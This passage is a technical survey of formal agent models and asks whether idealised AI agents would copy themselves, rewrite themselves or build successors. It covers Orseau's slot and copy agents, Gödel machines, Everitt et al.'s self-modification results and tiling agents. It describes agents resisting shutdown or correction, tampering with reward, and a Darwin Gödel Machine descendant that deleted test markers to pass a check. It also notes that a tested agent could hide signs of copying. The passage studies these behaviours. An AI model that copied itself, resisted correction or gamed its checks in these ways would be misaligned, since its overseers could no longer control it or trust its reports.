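Instead of imposing a rule, a designer might hope for a value function that gives the agent no reason to make copies. The copy-centred agent looks promising. Suppose it earns 1 at every step, and copying would produce a second agent that earns the same, with neither deleted. The value of copying is ½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 10, the same as the value of not copying. Making a thousand copies would also be worth 10. Nor can a copy increase its share of the average by copying itself, because its own copies divide its weight between them.

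But the agent is only indifferent to copying itself. If the step in which it copies itself gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, the total is 1.1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10.1 and it copies. With a reward of 0.9 for that step, the total is 9.9 and it does not. A small penalty for each copy would be enough to stop it in this example.

The fee needed to deter copying is much larger if the copies are better off than the original. Suppose the second machine gives a reward of 1.5 per step. Copying is then worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 15 = 12.5, and the agent will accept any fee below 2.5. If the second machine gives 0.5, copying is worth only 7.5, and the agent refuses even when there is no fee. This makes it safer, in this respect, than the infra-Bayesian agent of Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory, which counts only its best-off copy and would lose nothing by adding a worse one.

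A capable agent also may not average its copies' rewards. An agent that added them would value the two equal copies at 20 and would want as many copies as it could get. Orseau had to rule out adding because the total can be infinite, but it is finite if hardware limits the number of copies. With at most a thousand copies earning 1 each, the total cannot exceed 10,000. A designer who can choose the value function may choose averaging, but rationality does not require an AI that acquired its goals through training to average.

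### A slot-centred agent does not mind copies

The slot-centred agents refused in both experiments because accepting would have emptied their slot. Neither experiment tested whether they would accept a copy that left the original untouched, so their refusals don't show that an AI designed this way would never copy itself.

Suppose the static agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step in its slot, and copying starts a second agent elsewhere without affecting the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, copying and not copying are both worth 5. If copying raises the original's reward to 0.51 for that one step, it is worth 0.51 + 0.9 · 5 = 5.01, so the agent copies itself. Offered the same terms at every step, it would make a copy at every step. The agent gives its copies zero value, rather than negative value. A strict ban requires it to refuse to copy itself even when copying would earn it more reward.

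A slot-centred agent has no incentive to escape to another machine if that means leaving its own, and a copy surviving elsewhere would not compensate for its being switched off. This property is useful, but for the same reason the agent would resist any attempt to move it or shut it down, as far as its actions allowed.

### When copies can help each other

Omohundro expected AIs to copy themselves because copies are useful. Orseau assumes that agents never affect each other, which rules out this reason for copying, so neither paper proves that an agent would refuse a useful helper.

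The bank-account comparison shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on the assumption that copies elsewhere cannot send rewards to its slot. All copies of a static slot-centred agent value the same slot, so if they could send rewards to it, they would all work for the original. A copy that sent 0.5 per step would add 5 to the value of the original's future. The agent, which had seemed likely to stay in its own slot, would then have a strong reason to fill the others with copies.

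Orseau left interaction out because of what game theorists call the grain of truth problem, which was then unsolved. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI. In such an environment, it assigns zero probability to the truth, and the usual proofs that it learns to predict correctly no longer apply.

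*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addresses it by using a reflective oracle to widen the set of environments. The oracle picks out one consistent set of answers when each agent's beliefs depend on the others' beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes agents that come close to a Nash equilibrium even in a game whose rules they do not know at first. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The agents' strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can approach them through successive corrections but can never confirm that it has finished.

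So the obstacle that Orseau avoided is gone, and newer work suggests that identical agents may cooperate unusually well. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as the rest of it. One example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of an AI must each decide whether to cooperate. In a typical version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so classical game theory recommends it. An agent of the kind studied in the paper reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it compares the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection and cooperates.

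This affects whether Orseau's copy-centred agent copies itself. Suppose the agent can earn 2 on its own or make a copy and play this game with it once. If it expects both to defect, copying gives an average of 1, so it stays single. If it expects both to cooperate, the average is 3, so it copies itself. With averaging, the agent gains nothing just from having more copies, but it can still gain from making a copy that it expects to cooperate.

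The agents need not be exact copies for this. Meulemans and colleagues argue that AIs built from the same base model will make decisions in similar ways. They also prove that an agent that starts out favouring simple explanations will expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a world of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe. But their twins already exist when the game begins. A theory that predicts whether such an agent would create its twin would have to combine their account of interaction with Orseau's account of copying. It would probably predict more copying than his papers do.

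### Copies that are not exact

In Orseau's framework, the environment can copy or delete what is in a slot, but it cannot put a different program into an empty slot. A rule about copy sets would therefore not cover an AI that trained a new model or wrote a simpler program to do its work. Orseau's general definition lets an agent change its own memory before the copying stage, but the agents in his theorems keep a fixed policy and only add to their record of what has happened.

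Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, applies related mathematics to Parfit's teleporter in a way that could extend to altered copies. He describes an agent at a given moment by its mind-state, a detailed encoding of its brain or program. An agent in mind-state a gives another mind-state b a weight of roughly

w(b | a) ≈ 2^(−K(b | a)),

up to a constant factor, where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes b from a. If b takes 10 more bits to describe than some other mind-state does, its weight is about a thousand times smaller.

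To decide whether to use the teleporter, the agent divides the weight it gives to the mind-state it would have a day after teleporting by the weight it gives to the one it would have after staying at home. If the ratio is close to 1, teleporting is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to 0, teleporting amounts to suicide. Leuenberger expects AI agents that travel over the internet to face this question in practice.

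A small change to a program usually takes few bits to describe, so on this theory a slightly altered copy would matter to the agent almost as much as an exact one. But the weight doesn't depend on where b came from, so a similar agent that somebody else built could count for as much as a descendant. A ban would therefore still need a separate test of whether the agent had created b. Nobody can compute K exactly either, and Leuenberger calls finding usable approximations the "grand challenge" for theories of this kind.

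## Agents that can rewrite themselves and choose not to

The agents in Orseau's slot model keep the same program wherever they go. An agent that can edit its own code may later run a different program, which is in effect a successor that takes over the agent's hardware and memory. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, described self-modification as "just running a program that looks like yourself, with some changes". On this view, an AI that can run any code can already replace itself.

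Some ideal agents provably leave their goals alone even though they could change them at any time. A designer who wants an AI that never creates copies or successors might hope to extend these proofs to show that the AI would also have no incentive to make a second agent.

### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after its proof searcher proves that the rewrite is useful. A separate problem solver deals with the outside world. The machine's initial axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The machine can contain a description of its own code for the same reason that some programs can print their own source code.

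The proof searcher tries out candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of the form

utility of rewriting now > utility of carrying on with the present code.

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Running the present code includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, the machine never makes a rewrite when waiting for another would be better.

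Some rewrites are easy to justify. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine with negligible downsides, it may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. But any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for proofs about a new version that uses the same axioms. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that an agent's way of reasoning about its successors can easily be so powerful that it is inconsistent, or so weak that the agent cannot approve obviously good changes.

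The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A machine whose utility function rewards winning at chess would therefore usually keep it, because it would win fewer games with a different one.

The proof requirement applies only to the machine's own software. The problem solver can start out as an ordinary learning algorithm, and it needs no proof before it acts on the world, so the rule would not prevent an action that started a second machine elsewhere. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building faster hardware because it has proved that this will increase its total reward. The same reasoning might lead a machine to build helpers.

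### Testing new versions instead of proving them better

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of a proof, which they consider impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Their system instead tests each new version on programming tasks. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The agent can edit that code, but the language model never changes.

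In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. The chosen agent studies records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent, which joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best descendant solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the first agent made all the changes to later agents, progress soon slowed. Progress was also worse without the archive, because one bad change held back everything after it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so keeping only agents that improved on their parents would have lost it.

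In this system, the process is called self-modification, but the parent stays in the archive unchanged and can have more children. In the terms used here, every round creates a descendant. It is less clear whether the agent should count as the creator, since it writes its child's code but a program it cannot edit selects which agents have children and tests the new agents. A designer could stop the process by removing that program.

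*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, includes follow-up work on agents that produce descendants and on agents that modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by scoring an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. A ban on descendants would clearly cover the first system, but it would cover the second only if an altered agent counted as a new one.

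An agent can also pass a test by hiding the evidence the test relies on, a weakness that proof does not have. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to breed agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. The test looked for markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications to its lineage, because its parent had removed the markers despite an instruction not to change them. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Similarly, if a designer tested each new version of an AI for signs that it made copies, a version that hid the signs could pass.

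### When the world can change an agent's code

A Gödel machine controls every change to its software, but most real programs are stored in memory that other programs and people can alter. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies ideal agents whose environment can read and rewrite their code. Each agent also has a "delusion box", which lets it replace what it observes with anything it chooses.

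An agent that maximises an observed reward will use the box to set its reward permanently to the maximum of 1. After that, only losing its program can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always receives a reward of 0. The agent then gets 1 exactly when its code is intact. They compare it with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code remains in place and 0 otherwise. In this case the two agents have the same utility at every step, so they behave identically.

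An agent that seeks knowledge, by contrast, values observations that it could not have predicted, and it cannot get these from a box that it programs itself. It still tries to protect its code, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but it also has to explore the real world.

Neither kind of agent has a reason to avoid making others. The survival agent places no intrinsic value on a copy of its code on another machine, but a second program that repaired the original after damage, or kept people away from it, would increase the agent's expected utility. An agent whose only goal is to keep its own code unchanged may therefore have a strong motive to create such programs.

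### Choosing the next policy along with the next action

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent would change itself for the worse. In their model, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁).

At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action in the world, ǎₜ, such as a chess move, and the policy, πₜ₊₁, that will choose its next action. An agent that selects its present policy every time never modifies itself. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever one is best for that function. The agent can make any modification at any step, which is more freedom than a real system would have.

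How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. All three sum future utility, discounted by a factor γ, but they differ in which utility function is applied and which policy the agent is expected to follow.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that it will keep following its present policy, whatever modification it makes.
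- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the policy it selects now will choose its later actions.

In their example, a general-purpose AI plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and whether it wins. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

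For example, suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the AI gets an average reward of 0.5 per step when it plays well. If it changes its utility function so that every outcome gives it full utility, it has no reason to play well, so suppose that its average reward then falls to 0.1. Each kind of agent values keeping its utility function at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it |
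|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 5 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | The one it selects | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that always selecting the constant utility function is optimal for such an agent, since doing so achieves the highest value any policy can have, 1/(1 − γ). Predicting its future policy correctly would not prevent the change, because the agent would still judge the results by its new utility function. Afterwards, it might care only about staying switched on to keep receiving the maximum score.

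The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, because changing which modification it makes at a given step provably has no effect on the value it calculates. It might therefore type a self-modification command by accident, or damage its own circuits, without expecting any loss.

The realistic agent refuses to rewrite itself because it judges the change by its current utility function, and its future self would be content with any result and win fewer games. The 1.4 in the table is 0.5 for the present move plus the discounted value of playing badly from then on.

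### Why the realistic agent keeps its goals

The theorem for realistic agents is stronger than the example. For every optimal first policy, the action taken at each later step is as good by the original utility function as the one the first policy would have chosen, whichever policy is in use by then.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and considers a replacement that plays just as well, except that it resigns for no reason after one rare reply from the opponent. The agent assigns every possible reply a nonzero probability, so selecting this replacement has slightly lower expected utility than keeping a policy without the flaw, and an optimal policy never selects it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

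The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways. It can switch to code that makes the same moves by a different method, or accept a policy that would play badly in positions it will never reach.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof that an agent never modifies itself if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The result depends on how the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that the ignorant agent would also never modify itself under this rule, because it regards all modifications as equally good.

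The realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related conflict, in which changes that improve an agent's present performance also reduce its ability to learn from later feedback. Correction could then fail even if the agent didn't resist.

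The theorem also doesn't cover changes outside the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess AI might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it give high rewards for lost games. This would leave the AI's utility function unchanged but make the reward it measures meaningless.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

No real system finds the best action every time. Hibbard later wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his result about self-modification does not apply to agents that only approximately maximise expected utility. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how badly an agent can do when each of its choices comes within a small amount ε of the best available value.

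In the worst case, the value lost by step t, measured from that step onwards, is about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a constant factor. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the loss starts at 0.01 and reaches 10 at step 67. Since 10 is the most the agent could ever obtain, it may by then have lost everything.

This happens because the agent discounts future rewards. A new policy might work perfectly for 66 steps and then earn nothing for ever. Seen from the first step, the lost value is at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the change. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse because it gives future losses even less weight.

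Mistaken beliefs do less harm than errors in choosing actions. If the agent always chooses the best action according to a slightly inaccurate utility function or model of the world, being able to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss, and the loss does not grow with time. By its own standards, the agent has no reason to make itself less accurate. A designer who relies on an AI to preserve its own goals therefore has to worry more about small errors in how it chooses actions than about small errors in what it knows. These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this.

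### Why not simply punish self-modification?

Everitt and colleagues mention that a designer could make utility depend on modifications and punish all of them. They decline to do this because the realistic agent already avoids harmful modifications without punishment, and because some modifications are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations without changing its behaviour. It may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

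The second reason is weaker for a strict ban on descendants, because a designer who wants one has already accepted that it will rule out some useful descendants. The first reason fails completely, because no theorem shows that a realistic agent avoids making second agents. A designer would therefore have to add something to the agent's goals.

It is also harder to write a utility function that punishes creating descendants than one that punishes self-modification. In this model, a self-modification is a labelled part of the action, so the utility function could check whether πₜ₊₁ differs from πₜ. An agent creates a second agent through ordinary world actions, such as typing a command or sending a message, and the model does not label which of these actions create one.

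### An agent that its environment computes

The separate label for the next policy depends on a clear boundary between the agent and the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this boundary in two steps. It first puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent can propose its next policy, but the environment determines what that policy will be. The paper then removes the separate computer that ran the agent, so that the environment carries out the agent's computations.

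Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, and let πₜ be whatever the environment has turned it into by step t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value V(π₁) among those no longer than a fixed number of bits.

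The formula contains no actions or observations, because both are now part of what the environment does. Only the people who write π₁ make a real choice, and they are part of the environment too. The length limit applies only to the initial program, which can later grow to any size.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are live or dead. The initial program fills a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial program keeps it intact for the longest expected time.

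Suppose one program only dodges gliders, and its heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. Another program builds a separate machine that intercepts most gliders, which reduces the risk to 1% and raises the average to 100 steps. The second program is better by this formula. The calculation is the same whether the interceptor is a subagent, a tool or part of the agent's body.

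The symbol πₜ does not settle the question either, because after the first step it stands only for the part of the environment that the utility function examines. The heart may drift away from its original cells, or the utility function may examine the whole grid. If the old pattern disappears and a similar one forms next to it, the formula does not determine whether the agent has moved, changed or left a successor. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, but they do not answer it.

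A designer could still easily ban second hearts by having the utility function examine the whole grid and return 0 whenever it contained more than one heart. But this penalises the existence of a second heart, whoever made it. If another appeared by chance, the best program would be one that destroyed it. An AI with a similar rule might attack copies that its own developers had started. To avoid this, the rule would have to refer to what caused the second heart, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

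The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues keep part of the boundary between agent and environment, but they learn about their own behaviour the same way they learn about everything else.

In the 2016 model, the agent already knows exactly how each action will modify it. Everitt and colleagues call a general ability to learn such consequences an important next step. Self-prediction could help here, because an agent that predicts its own behaviour could in principle learn that a certain command tends to make it play worse chess.

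In this framework, the agent receives a copy's behaviour as observations, separate from its own series of actions, so it can tell itself apart from the copy. But it would observe a copy it had made in the same way as one made by its developers, so self-prediction alone does not provide a rule for attributing a copy to its maker.

### A second agent with the same goals

The realistic agent refuses to change its goals because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the agent's current goals. This gives it no reason to avoid making a second agent with the same goals, and often gives it a reason to make one.

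Suppose the chess AI can use the bug in its interface to start another program that analyses positions for it, raising its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7 from the next step onwards. Starting the program is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, compared with 5 for playing alone, so the realistic agent starts it. The agent still selects its present policy at every step, so it counts as non-modifying and the theorem holds, even though the agent has created a descendant.

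Goal preservation can still help enforce a ban if the designer puts the ban into the utility function. A penalty for creating other agents depends on what happens in the world, not on how the agent has modified itself, so the theorem for realistic agents applies to it. The agent will not delete the penalty from its own code, because its future self would then create agents that its present utility function penalizes. Omohundro's worry that an AI would build a proxy to get around such a rule would apply only if the penalty did not cover the proxy.

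A penalty that sets the chess AI's utility to 0 only for the step in which it starts the second program is too small, since 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 is still more than 5. Setting its utility to 0 for that step and every later one would be enough, but if the AI ever created a descendant by mistake, it would then have no reason to avoid creating more. Halving all later utility for each new descendant would avoid this problem, provided that no helper could more than double the AI's reward.

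An AI that is only nearly optimal might not keep the penalty. With the same discount factor and an error of 0.01, it could accept a new policy of obeying the ban for 66 steps and then ignoring it.

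## Agents that must prove their successors safe

The chess AI benefits from starting a helper program only if the program behaves as expected. A more cautious agent might refuse to build a helper, or a new version of itself, until it had proved that the result would serve its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 paper. They wanted a design that approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, so that each new agent keeps the same goal. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

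They aimed to make succession safe, whereas an avoidance constraint aims to prevent it. But an agent built to the simplest version of their design cannot approve any successor that reasons the way it does, so a designer who wants no successors might hope to exploit this failure.

In the announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proofs rather than tests. An AI may change itself many times, so small risks add up. If each change had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the AI's goals, a thousand changes would have a 63% chance of ruining them. A valid proof from true axioms adds no such risk.

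### What the parent has to prove

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal, G, is that the dam never overflows. The agent reasons in a theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for proving things from them. T might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with axioms that describe the dam. The agent takes an action a only if it finds a proof in T of

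a → G,

which means that if the agent takes action a, the dam will never overflow.

The parent can build a child to take over the gates. The child also uses T and follows the same rule. The parent would try to reason as follows, where □P means "T proves P".

1. The child's code lets it take an action b only after it finds a proof that b is safe. So if the child takes b, then □(b → G).
2. Whatever T proves is true. So if □(b → G), then b → G.
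3. Therefore, if the child takes b, the dam will never overflow.
4. The child will take some action, so building the child achieves G.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the child's code. The fourth step assumes that the parent can also prove that the child will act in some way, as Weaver (2013) makes explicit in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*.

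This argument covers every action the child might take without predicting which one it will choose. The parent needs such an argument if the child is to be smarter than the parent. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the Vingean principle. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) states that an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* similarly argues that a parent that models its child's decisions directly can rule out bad ones only if the child is in some sense less intelligent.

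The argument fails at the second step, which requires the parent to prove in T that everything T proves is true. The parent cannot prove this, even though we may be confident of it.

### Löb's theorem

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. If a theory T could prove its own soundness, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic.

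Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more specific. For any statement P,

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. The proof also uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, T can prove that it does. T can prove that whenever it proves both A and A → B, it proves B. T can also prove □A → □□A for every statement A.

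Suppose T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of the following.

1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), because a proof of L can be combined with the proof of line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L, because T has just proved L.
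9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

For the dam, P is the statement b → G. The parent can therefore prove the second step of its argument for an action b only if it can already prove that b is safe. To approve the child, it would have to prove that every action available to the child is safe. If the child will be able to open or shut the gates during a flood, the parent cannot do this, because shutting them is unsafe.

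Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It does not show that the child is dangerous, because the child follows the same rule as its parent, so anyone who trusts T has as much reason to trust the child as the parent.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions the proof needs, and become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

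### A weaker theory for each generation

The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating, for each formula, that if T₀ proves the formula, it is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. A parent that uses T₂ can then approve a child that uses T₁, and that child can approve a grandchild that uses T₀, which gives three generations.

- The first agent uses T₂ and considers a child that uses T₁. The second step of its argument is now "whatever T₁ proves is true", which the axioms of T₂ supply. The first agent builds the child.
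- The second agent uses T₁, and its axioms supply the same step for T₀. It builds a child that uses T₀.
- The third agent can still operate the gates, but it cannot approve a child that uses T₀, because T₀ does not prove its own soundness.

The first agent does not have to analyse the third, because the second agent will build it only after proving in T₁ that doing so achieves G, and T₂ implies that such proofs are correct.

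In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts with T₇ can use this argument to justify only seven successive rewrites. An agent whose theory proves every Tₙ sound still faces a limit. It can approve a child that uses any Tₙ, but it has to choose one, and if it chooses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, the line has a million generations left.

Later generations can also prove fewer mathematical theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player eventually wins, whatever order they cut the heads in. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. If T₀ is PA, then T₁ can prove the general result, because it has the axiom that PA's proofs are correct. An agent that uses T₁ therefore gives up this ability if it replaces itself with one that uses T₀.

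### A chain with no bottom

The indices can also increase from parent to child. Suppose the axioms of T₀ state that T₁ is sound, those of T₁ state that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. Every agent could then approve a child, so no generation would be the last.

In its simplest form, this sequence is inconsistent. Adding one to each theory's number turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ proves whatever T₀ does, and it also proves that whatever T₁ proves is true. So T₀ proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

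Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each Tₙ consists of PA and the axioms

ψ(n) → (whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true).

For any particular n, Tₙ can confirm ψ(n) by a finite calculation, so it can prove the next theory sound. But T₀ cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. T₀ therefore cannot prove that adding one to all the numbers always works.

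Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin and Fallenstein.

The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false. T₀ can show that if ψ(n) held for every n, the renumbering would work and T₀ would be inconsistent. From this it derives that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. If the agent's goal were to find a contradiction in ZFC, for example, it could prove that searching through all possible proofs would succeed, and it would start a search that would probably never end.

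### Sound theories for simpler goals

At a workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence of theories that are actually true, provided that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with the single extra axiom

ψ(n) → (Tₙ₊₁ is consistent).

Consistency is a weaker property than soundness, but it is enough to guarantee that a proof of the dam's safety is correct, provided the dam's behaviour is computable. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the dam will never overflow, but it does overflow at some time. A step-by-step calculation of the dam's behaviour up to that time would then give a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the dam overflows. Tₙ₊₁ would prove both a statement and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

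This reasoning works for any goal whose failure a finite calculation could show. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". The reasoning does not work for the goal that somebody will eventually press a certain button, because a consistent theory might wrongly prove that this will happen, and no calculation up to a particular time could contradict that proof.

To see why the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that 3 is the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. Then ψ(3) is false, so the extra axiom of T₃ adds nothing to PA. T₂ amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", T₁ to PA plus "T₂ is consistent", and T₀ to PA plus "T₁ is consistent". ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, and the same reasoning works for any other number in place of 3, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

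If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it is, because the derivation of a contradiction can be checked mechanically. From this, ZFC could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is then also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is not.

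Fallenstein also shows that, from some point in the sequence onwards, all the theories have equal mathematical strength by a standard measure. An agent that starts from that point can have any number of generations of descendants without further loss of strength by this measure.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare discounted rewards. Discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible, so a claim that one action is worth at least as much as another is equivalent to a series of claims about finite periods. If the rewards are computable, a calculation can check each claim, so consistency is again enough.

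More complicated goals need stronger properties than consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) studies a series of such properties called n-consistency. Ordinary consistency is the case n = 0, and each higher level guarantees that the theory's proofs are correct for a more complicated class of statements. The dam examples here illustrate the first three classes.

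| Example of a goal | Property the parent can rely on | Can a program list an endless chain of theories that have this property and each prove that the next has it? |
|---|---|---|
| The dam never overflows | Consistency | Yes |
| After every day, there is a later day on which the dam generates power | 1-consistency | Yes |
| For every gate, there is a day after which it never jams | 2-consistency | No |

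Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh had already proved the negative result in the last row. Łełyk and Walsh ask whether such a chain could exist if no program could list it, and find that the answer depends on how the chain is described in arithmetic. They also recount an older result that, even for ordinary consistency, PA cannot prove that every theory in such a chain proves the next one consistent. An agent may be able to approve its immediate successor, but this does not give it a general proof in PA that the line will continue for ever.

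### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and child use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, k, for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies. The new axioms state that if k is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with k replaced by k − 1.

Each agent acts only if it can prove that its action is safe for k steps. If the child proves this, the parent can conclude that the child's action is safe for k − 1 steps, which is enough because building the child takes one step. The child can approve its own child in the same way. The number of steps falls by one with each generation, as in the descending chain, but it has no fixed starting value, so no particular generation is the last.

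The axioms are consistent because they are true whatever number k stands for. If k is 0, the new axioms require nothing. If they are true when k is 5, everything the theory proves is also true when k is 5. When k is 6, the axioms require only that everything the theory proves be true with k replaced by k − 1, which is 5, so they are true for 6 as well. The same reasoning extends to 7 and every number after it.

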